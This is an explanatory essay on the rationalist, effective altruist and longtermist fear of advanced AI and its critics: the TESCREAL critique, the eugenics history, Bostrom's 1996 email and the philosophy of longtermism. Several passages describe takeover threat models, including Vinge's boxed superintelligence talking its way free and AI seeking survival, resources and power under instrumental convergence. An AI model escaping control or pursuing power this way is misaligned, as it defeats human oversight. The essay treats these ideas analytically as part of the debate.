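# Rationalists, Effective Altruists and the Fear of Advanced AI: What Their Critics Say

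## Who the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are and what they fear from AI

The rationalist community and effective altruism are overlapping movements that took shape in the 2000s. The rationalist community formed around a few blogs about clear thinking, and effective altruism around a group of Oxford philosophers who wanted charity to do more good. Members of both did much to spread the view that humanity faces a dangerous transition from today's AI to machines far more capable than people, during which humanity could lose everything. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, developed within effective altruism and is one reason its members give for caring about that danger. The three names often appear together in disputes about AI, most recently in Washington in September 2026, and people who use them angrily tend to treat them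 as interchangeable.

### Two communities and where they meet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, is the central figure among the rationalists, and his interest in AI predates the community. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to build what he called friendly AI. From 2006 he wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, where readers could post their own essays. His posts from 2006 to 2009, which readers call the Sequences, became the community's common reading.

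Rationalists use "rationality" to mean the skills of forming true beliefs and acting to reach one's goals. They draw on psychologists' work on cognitive biases and on Bayesian inference, a rule for revising the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. Bayesian thinking shapes much of how they discuss AI, because it treats a probability as a degree of belief, which lets a person assign one to an event that has never happened, such as human extinction.

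Yudkowsky published a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction between 2010 and 2015 that teaches the community's methods, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reached a wider readership with the blog Slate Star Codex, which he started in 2013 and replaced with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. The community is most concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where some members share houses.

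Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they judge highly effective. The philosopher Peter Singer, who had long argued that distance does not weaken the duty to help a stranger, was a major influence. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when MacAskill and Benjamin Todd also started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The movement's defining principle is impartiality. Members who applied it to people in other countries funded global health, others extended it to farmed animals, and those who extended it to future generations came to focus on the survival of humanity.

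The two groups exchanged ideas, often in person, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and the university closed in 2024. Bostrom made the academic case for worries that Yudkowsky was airing online, and Ord worked there on risks to humanity's survival. By the 2010s members of both groups were reading the same blogs and applying for jobs at the same organisations.

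The groups are still distinct. Rationalists subscribe to a way of thinking and effective altruists to a moral project, and a person can hold either commitment without the other. Someone can give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities and have no opinion on superintelligence, or worry about superintelligence and feel no particular duty to distant strangers. People on the edges call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent", which makes it hard to count the members or say what "the movement" believes.

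Longtermism is younger than either community. MacAskill and Ord coined the word around 2017, and its meaning has shifted since. In a comment on Alexander's essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), MacAskill defined longtermism as the belief that people today should do far more to protect the interests of future generations. Strong longtermism is the view that protecting those interests is *the* key moral priority of our time. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim, partly because he is more confident of it and thinks both views lead to the same actions most of the time. Critics often argue against the strong version.

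### The ideas behind the fear

The oldest piece of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was hopeful about it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His one condition was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under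 control".

At a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the name "singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing models of the future stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

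Vinge thought Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that the obvious remedies would fail. Governments could not forbid the technology, because its military and economic advantages are so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Locking the machine up would fail because, thinking a million times faster than its guards, it would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Building strict rules into its mind would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the rivals. He took human extinction seriously as a possible outcome, and thought it might not be the most frightening one.

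Such disasters still lacked a general category. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and reserved the term "existential risk" for those that are both global and terminal. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could recover. The definition includes more than extinction. If humanity lived on comfortably but never developed the technology to become something more than human, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster, of the type he called a "crunch".

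Bostrom, who was then at Yale, ranked the sudden disasters roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He recommended developing superintelligence early, since it could help with the other dangers. But his example of how it could go wrong has lasted. Someone gives a superintelligence a mathematics problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer to work out the answer, killing the person who asked.

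That story illustrates the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, above all when it is more capable than they are. The machine in the story pursues its goal very competently, without malfunction or malice, but the goal leaves out nearly everything its makers care about. Modern language models train on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about how people ought to treat one another, so a lack of information about human values is no longer the main obstacle. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord says the difficulty now is "making them care".

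### The dangerous transition and Ord's numbers

Bostrom opened his 2002 paper by suggesting that humankind "may be rapidly approaching a critical phase in its career", and wrote that people needed to better understand the transition from a human to a "posthuman" society. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. The best-known version of this idea is in Ord's *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. Ord uses "the precipice" to mean our own age, in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but lacks the wisdom and institutions to make sure that it does not. He calls the state beyond it "existential security", in which risk is low and stays low.

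The book has a table of Ord's 2020 estimates of the chance that each source of risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. People on all sides of the debate have quoted them ever since.

| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
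| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks together | about 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk, and Ord rated it a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count unless it also led to one of these outcomes.

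Ord's figure for AI is a considered judgement, not a calculation from frequency data. He asked readers to treat his numbers as showing the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. His total also assumes that humanity recognises the danger and acts on it; with business as usual he put the risk about twice as high. MichaelA (2020), a sympathetic reader who posted *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* on the movement's own forum, thought even a factor of three sounded overconfident for such a topic. MichaelA also could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers only an AI that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals, or also an obedient AI that makes a catastrophic mistake or faithfully serves a tyrant, so two people who both say "1 in 10" may have different disasters in mind.

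Ord has not replaced the table. In the 2024 talk he judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while for AI he saw many changes but no clear overall direction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that longtermists now seem more occupied with AI risks short of extinction than they were a decade ago. Hutchinson suggests that this is because alignment has come to look more promising and worries about US governance have grown, but allows that the reasons may be partly sociological.

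### The argument in five steps

The following summary of the case for putting AI risk first draws on its best-known statements, because nobody in either community has issued an official version.

1. **The future is vast and counts morally.** If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born, and their lives matter as much as ours.
2. **This period is unusually dangerous.** Existential risk is far higher now than it was for most of history, because people have only recently acquired technologies that could end the human story.
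3. **AI may soon improve itself beyond human level.** Once AI systems can do AI research, progress could speed up sharply and carry them well past their makers.
4. **Such AI would by default have the wrong goals and seek power.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and agents with very different goals would want the same means, such as survival, resources and power (instrumental convergence).
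5. **So reducing this risk comes first.** A small cut in the chance of losing everything is worth more than the other good that the same money and effort could do.

The last step rests on expected value, the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When the value at stake is enormous, even a slight change in probability makes a large difference to the expected value. Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Step 2 also depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the danger will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If the hypothesis is false, humanity would probably perish in a later century even if it survived this one, so saving it now would be worth much less.

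Many members accept steps 3 and 4 without step 1. If powerful AI is coming within decades and would probably be hostile to human interests, people alive today have good reason to worry, even without considering the distant future. Alexander made this case in 2022, in the essay MacAskill replied to. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and concluded that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

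Alexander supported the point with arithmetic. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the death of everyone now alive is worth about 7,000 lives. Saving that many people through the most effective poverty charities would cost roughly $30 million. So a project that lowers the risk by one in a million for less than $30 million can be expected to save more people now alive than those charities would with the same money, and Alexander expected $30 million to lower the risk by much more. He had to contrive a case where longtermism changes the answer, a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist would choose the chance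 to prevent the war, for the sake of everyone who would otherwise never be born.

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, a pseudonymous member of the movement, made a similar argument in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, complaining that talk of longtermism hides how pressing the problem is for people alive now. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, written from outside the movement, made the same point in its subtitle, which says that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

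MacAskill warned in reply to Alexander that if step 1 is dropped, people who care only about themselves and their contemporaries might push for faster AI. They might decide that what a well-behaved superintelligence could give them, including a vastly longer life, is worth the gamble. Some people now reason in much this way. Matthew Barnett, who works on automating labour with AI, defends accelerating AI because he expects it to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people alive today. His *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) explains why he does not let effects over billions of years decide the matter.

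Step 3 divides the communities as well. Ord now thinks that AI systems improving AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible enough to prepare for. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means systems capable of taking over the world and already at least doubling the pace of science. He favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. Yudkowsky also looks to legislation, and in April 2026 he published an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. People who disagree about how fast the danger will arrive can still ask governments for similar measures.

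### The critics

Opponents often call people who hold these fears "doomers", a usually hostile label for anyone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. The opponents have little in common, and some disagree with one another more than with the people they criticise.

- **AI ethics researchers** study the harms of existing AI, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and object that the fear of extinction draws attention and money away from them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a scenario of human extinction or subjugation that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", and traces its influence in how resources are allocated. Some critics in this group also attack the ideas' ancestry: Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined the label TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that includes rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism,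 and Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern for safety.
- **Analytic philosophers** take the argument premise by premise, and several of them, including some with ties to effective altruism, doubt that the far future can carry the weight placed on it or that the present is as perilous as Ord believes.
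- **Sceptics about AI progress** reject step 3, because they doubt that current methods lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or that AI can improve itself without running into hard limits.
- **Opponents of regulation**, among them investors, AI developers and since September 2026 senior US officials, hold that these fears serve to justify controls that would cost the public more than they protect it.
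- **Former or dissenting insiders** know the communities at first hand and criticise how they live, argue and spend money, sometimes while still sharing their fear of AI.

Some critics fit none of these groups neatly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect AI to transform the economy but reject the prediction that it will kill everyone. They found no single text that unites the AI safety community, so they criticized a book by Yudkowsky and Soares instead. The political journal Talking Points Memo came to the subject as an outsider during the September 2026 dispute. Its article *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* dismisses the popular versions of all three movements' ideas as largely absurd, but does not conclude from this that "AI is fine".

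## Evidence from history: are the ideas rooted in eugenics and utopian belief?

The claim that the fear of advanced AI is rooted in eugenics rests mainly on one paper. In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published "The TESCREAL Bundle" by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who was a longtermist until about 2019. They asked why so many organisations treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. In the abstract, they trace the values behind much of the work on AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

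Their main target is the effort to build AGI, but other critics have applied the argument to people who fear it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which describes the dispute between AI ethics and alignment researchers, reports that some ethicists think these ideologies deprive alignment work of its moral and intellectual legitimacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the history to the AI safety movement and argues that the humanity the movement promises to save does not really include Black people. Whether the history is right is a separate question from whether it would discredit the fear of AI.

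### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on its projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) goes through their argument step by step for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The table below follows notes that Globaia compiled from the paper.

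| Ideology | Central idea | Some of the people linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, Max More, David Pearce, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More, Tom Morrow, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a rupture in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
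| Cosmism | Posthuman and artificial minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom |
| Longtermism | The long-term future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves |

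Bostrom appears in four rows and Yudkowsky in three, and this overlap is a large part of the case for treating the seven ideologies as a bundle. Gebru and Torres say the ideologies also share an ancestry in eugenics, a belief in both paradise and apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes. They say wealthy supporters such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz give the ideologies great influence in the technology industry. They also argue that a system meant to do everything cannot undergo proper safety tests, and that talk of existential risk helps companies escape blame for harm they have already done.

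They concede that many people who work on AI do not hold these views or know how close they are to people who do, but they claim that the ideologies still drive the race to AGI. This claim is harder to check than who belonged to which group, because it depends on what companies would have done if the ideologies had never existed. Vinge expected military and economic advantage to be enough of a motive. To show that he was wrong, a historian would need cases where belief, rather than the prospect of profit or power, decided what a laboratory did.

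### From Galton to Julian Huxley

Eugenics began with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. Eugenicists encouraged people with traits they considered desirable to have more children (positive eugenics) and stopped people they judged unfit from having any (negative eugenics). Gebru and Torres call this movement the first wave and date its decline to the 1970s. They date the second wave from the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation instead of breeding them over many. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the older movement. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and present the TESCREAL bundle as the prime example of second-wave eugenics.

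The British biologist Julian Huxley was prominent in both eugenics and transhumanism. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, uses his private papers to trace his thinking. In February 1951 Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it transhumanism. He used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a 1957 essay. According to Globaia's notes, he developed the idea while president of the British Eugenics Society, but he held that post from 1959 to 1962, after the essay had appeared.

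Even with this correction, Huxley's transhumanism is hard to separate from his eugenics. He promoted eugenic policies between the wars, and throughout his life he wanted to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children. He also proposed that couples choose sperm from selected donors. A text by Oliver Dürr on the University of Fribourg's website quotes Huxley telling a 1962 symposium that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that its hereditary quality was declining. Dunér treats eugenics as integral to Huxley's transhumanism. Huxley thought that natural selection had reached a dead end and that humanity, as an unfinished animal, had to direct its own evolution or perish.

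Historians disagree about how far eugenics survived the Second World War. In Daniel Kevles's account, Nazi crimes largely discredited it as a social programme. Alison Bashford and Philippa Levine see no sudden break, and point to moderate, non-racist versions that continued. Dunér uses the historian Nathaniel Comfort's phrase "eugenic impulse" for a wish to relieve suffering and perfect people that is also found in ordinary medicine. She says that contemporary transhumanism undeniably has ties to eugenic thought, but warns that calling transhumanists the heirs of eugenics can obscure how widely others share the impulse, including parents who use prenatal tests.

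Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics meant state coercion, whereas they stand for individual choice. Huxley did want a scientific elite to plan for the species, while the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s distrusted planners of every kind. But the defence is weaker than it sounds, because eugenics also worked through liberal institutions and voluntary measures. The historian Diane Paul has observed that supporters and critics of human enhancement both describe eugenics in terms of brutal state control. This description suits both sides, since it lets supporters deny any resemblance and critics use the word itself as a condemnation.

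### From Huxley to the Extropians, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Dunér documents some of the steps between Huxley and the modern movement. In *Cyborg* (1965), D. S. Halacy adopted Huxley's idea of the transhuman and treated him as an authority on human evolution. In the same year Timothy Leary, the psychologist who championed psychedelic drugs, helped edit a collection that reprinted an essay by Huxley. Leary was later a friend of Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a *Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983.

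Other links between Huxley and the modern movement are harder to trace. Robert Ettinger, who popularised freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 but later said he could not remember where he had first come across the word. Dunér does not claim that Huxley produced the modern movement, and she accepts that the broader trends might have developed the same way if he had never coined the term.

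The historical evidence is much better from 1988, when Max More and T. O. Morrow started the journal *Extropy*. More also founded the Extropy Institute, which held conferences through the 1990s, and the Extropians' mailing list brought together people interested in life extension, nanotechnology and AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in that decade. Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998 and then his institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky started the organisation that became MIRI. Ben Goertzel, who also took part in Extropian discussions, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote openly of wanting to create "transhuman AGI".

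Specific people connect the Extropians with today's organisations, and texts connect Huxley with some of the Extropians' predecessors. But the link between eugenic values and the wish for AGI is inferred from a resemblance. Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence and the builders of AGI prize it, so Gebru and Torres conclude that the builders inherited the preoccupation. That may be true, but computer scientists had other reasons to be interested in intelligence, including that they were trying to get machines to do things that require it.

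A full history of the fear of AI would include eugenics, but only as one of its sources, because ideas about AI also came from outside this line of descent. Huxley never spoke directly of joining people to machines, and Dunér finds that, unlike later transhumanists, he did not imagine a future without organic life. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not rely on human heredity.

### Bostrom's email and the charge of inherited prejudice

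Gebru and Torres quote prominent people in the movements to show that the old prejudices survive. The most notorious example is a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. Torres found it in the list's archive and published much of it in January 2023, in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom wrote that Black people are "more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most people would take it for hatred, and used a racial slur to show what they would hear. He argued that such bluntness, which he and others on the list enjoyed, might be a poor way to talk to outsiders. He denied disliking Black people and said he might be wrong about the facts.

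Before publishing, Torres had asked Anders Sandberg, a long-time colleague of Bostrom's, whether the message was genuine, and Bostrom learned it was about to come out. In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours at the time. He also wrote that it did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with the message's words "think it is true". He raised the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, but took no position and left it to people with more knowledge. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening, including some uses that count as enhancement.

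Torres saw the apology as public relations and found it hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believed what he had written. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's defence of it were worse than the email, because both men had prepared them for the public. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, condemned Bostrom's words as "recklessly flawed and reprehensible" and said that all people count equally.

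Some members were also unhappy with that statement. In a saved copy of Hashim (2023), *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, and its discussion, the statement has 5 points from readers' votes, while an objection by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has 177. Habryka complained that the statement confidently made a wrong claim and pretended to speak for a community it did not accurately represent. Readers could agree with him for many reasons, so the votes do not measure support for the email. A commenter on the post *I support Bostrom* argued that Bostrom had not endorsed the email on reflection even in 1996, and still did not.

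Oxford University opened an investigation. The College Fix quotes a university statement condemning the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract he added to his page.

Torres says the email matters less than what Bostrom and others wrote later. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually able people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Torres quotes this passage but not its continuation, where Bostrom notes that IQ scores had been rising and says that genetic evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. The passage shows that Bostrom took an old eugenic worry seriously enough to list it, but not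 that he thought it was urgent.

Torres quotes a leaked email in which Scott Alexander called "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ in traits such as intelligence for genetic reasons, "probably partially correct". Gebru and Torres also cite Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested for rating people's potential. She says that someone with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and that only an IQ above 120 would have earned them. If her account is right, the concern with IQ extended beyond private conversation to at least one draft procedure.

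These examples are evidence about the people who wrote them and what their circles tolerated, but not about how common such views are. Torres chose them because they are offensive, gives no count of members who disagree, and acknowledges that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold these views. Even on the Extropians' list, some people objected to Bostrom's message and to another participant's wish to separate the races. Establishing that prejudice is pervasive would require comparing a fair sample of members or texts with a similar group, such as academics or software engineers.

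### Apocalypse and salvation

Critics compare transhumanism to a religion, and Huxley himself called it one. Darwin's theory had left evolution without a purpose. Huxley wanted it to have one, so he gave humanity the job of directing evolution from then on.

In a 2008 article, "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both he found people who feel at odds with a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to living there in better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology, rather than God, to bring this about. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council adds that in these stories, as in many religious ones, upheaval has to come before paradise.

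The two writers Geraci discusses are optimists. Gebru and Torres extend the pattern to people who fear AI, because these people often also say that a well-aligned AGI could solve all our problems, while a badly aligned one would mean doom by default. On this reading, hope and fear are parts of the same belief. *Whose Safety?* goes further, arguing that the threat of apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from developing AGI and makes them want to build it first.

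Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, has read believers' books and done fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and people interested in the singularity. She found both hope and despair among them. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which helped make the idea famous. Singler compares the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, and sees religious ways of thinking in a group that considers itself secular. Some former members allege that the communities also behave like a cult, but comparing ideas cannot settle that question because it concerns conduct.

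In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks what he calls an ideology of technological salvation, which he finds among longtermists, believers in the singularity and billionaires who want to settle space. He says it treats every problem as technical, suits companies that depend on growth, and promises escape from all limits, including death. He also argues that much of what it promises could not happen. Mars is a terrible place to live, and energy use cannot keep growing by a steady percentage for ever, even in a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. These physical arguments are the stronger part of his case against space settlement and endless growth, and they don't depend on comparing Silicon Valley to a religion. They have little bearing on the danger from AI on Earth.

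Comparing texts can show that two stories have the same structure, and sometimes why people find them gripping. To show that one story came from the other, a historian also needs evidence of contact, such as a citation, a letter or a religious upbringing. Dunér warns that people who search for the precursors of transhumanism risk finding "similarities rather than correlations". She is discussing attempts to trace transhumanism to Francis Bacon or Descartes, but her warning applies equally to attempts to trace it to the Book of Revelation.

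A story's resemblance to prophecies of paradise and apocalypse is also weak evidence about whether it is true. In the 1950s many people believed that atomic energy would bring either abundance or the end of civilisation, and those who worried about nuclear war were right to do so. The comparison also fits some people in the bundle better than others. Kurzweil expects deliverance, but Yudkowsky expects a disaster that he wants governments to prevent by law, which makes his view unlike a typical prophecy.

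### Brennan's reply

The fullest reply to the idea of a bundle is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* by Ozy Brennan, who writes from within the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Brennan begins by granting that the label is useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the best invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. The acronym can help an outsider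 notice assumptions that the two sides no longer argue about.

Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. By calling the bundle a new secular religion, Torres treats these people as followers of a creed they have never accepted. Brennan adds in a footnote that many people working on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

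Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan is "all for religion". This is a fair answer to the suggestion that secular hope is sinister, but it doesn't address Geraci's narrower observation that particular predictions about AI follow an apocalyptic plot.

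Much of the essay is about what members do with their ideas. Torres finds the movements dangerous partly because their philosophers discuss repugnant thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare an immense number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school discuss such cases, and that Torres has little evidence that anyone acts on these. Members talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion even when they cannot say exactly where it goes wrong. Brennan admits that they find it hard to explain why they stop at one point rather than another. Brennan sees Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, as the kind of wrongdoer that any large movement contains. Other members condemned what he did.

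Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who do not will worry more about climate change, whatever their views on future generations. On this view, critics of the fear should argue about whether AI threatens human survival, and the history of transhumanism is irrelevant.

Brennan ends the essay by attacking Torres's alternative. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and for ending economic growth, and Brennan asks what would then become of premature babies in intensive care. Brennan concludes that both sides care about future people and have a utopia in mind, but disagree about what it should look like. These arguments may be a good reason to reject Torres's programme, but Torres could be wrong about economic growth and still be right about the Extropians.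 Brennan's reply weakens the claim that the seven ideologies are a single camp with a single plan, but it never addresses the alleged descent from eugenics, the email or the quotations about race and IQ.

### When does the origin of a belief matter?

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a belief because of its origin without examining the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of their experiments. Galton, a eugenicist, worked out the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, and researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms rely on it today. Huxley, also a eugenicist, helped to build the modern theory of evolution and was the first head of UNESCO, and few people would abandon either because he supported eugenics.

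A dispute from 2023 shows how easy it is to commit the fallacy. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had begun to write about "rogue AI". People of Color in Tech (2023) reports that Gebru announced that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, and noted that he cited people like Bostrom. Bengio's argument might still be wrong, but citing Bostrom doesn't make it wrong. A critic would have to find the step in the argument that fails.

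The origins of a belief matter when we take it on trust. For example, a reader who cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI has to ask how reliable he is. The history helps here, though eugenics is the least useful part of it. Agreement among a hundred people is much more impressive if they reached the same conclusion separately than if they read the same blogs, worked at the same institutes and learned the argument from one another. The links that Gebru and Torres document best, between people, mailing lists and organisations, are therefore a reason to discount agreement within the movements, but not arguments that an outsider can check.

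The origin of a belief can also count against it if people would have believed it whether or not it was true. Someone who longs for immortality may believe in a coming singularity on very thin evidence. Such wishful thinking plausibly explains some of the optimism that Geraci studied. It explains the fear less well, since few people wish for extinction, although a person may enjoy feeling that they are among the few who can prevent it. To use this argument against a particular believer, a critic needs to know how that person came to the belief and whether they change their mind when the evidence changes.

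Values are different, because no experiment can confirm them as experiments confirmed Kekulé's ring. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes what he calls a "crunch", a comfortable future without posthumans. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". The inherited transhumanist ideal is part of what "existential risk" means here, and a reader who does not share that ideal has good reason to remove it from the definition. The definition would still include human extinction, and the question of how likely AI is to cause it would remain.

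## Philosophical analysis of longtermism: how much the far future can count

Longtermists put the danger from AI ahead of poverty and disease largely because of how many people might live in the future. Some philosophers accept the longtermists' ethics and check their arithmetic, while others think we can't decide what to do by arithmetic of this kind. The arithmetic depends on the time of perils hypothesis, the often unstated assumption that the danger is temporary.

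### The case from future lives

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should above all try to ensure that humanity eventually settles space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ people. On this view, safety matters far more than speed, and Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years.

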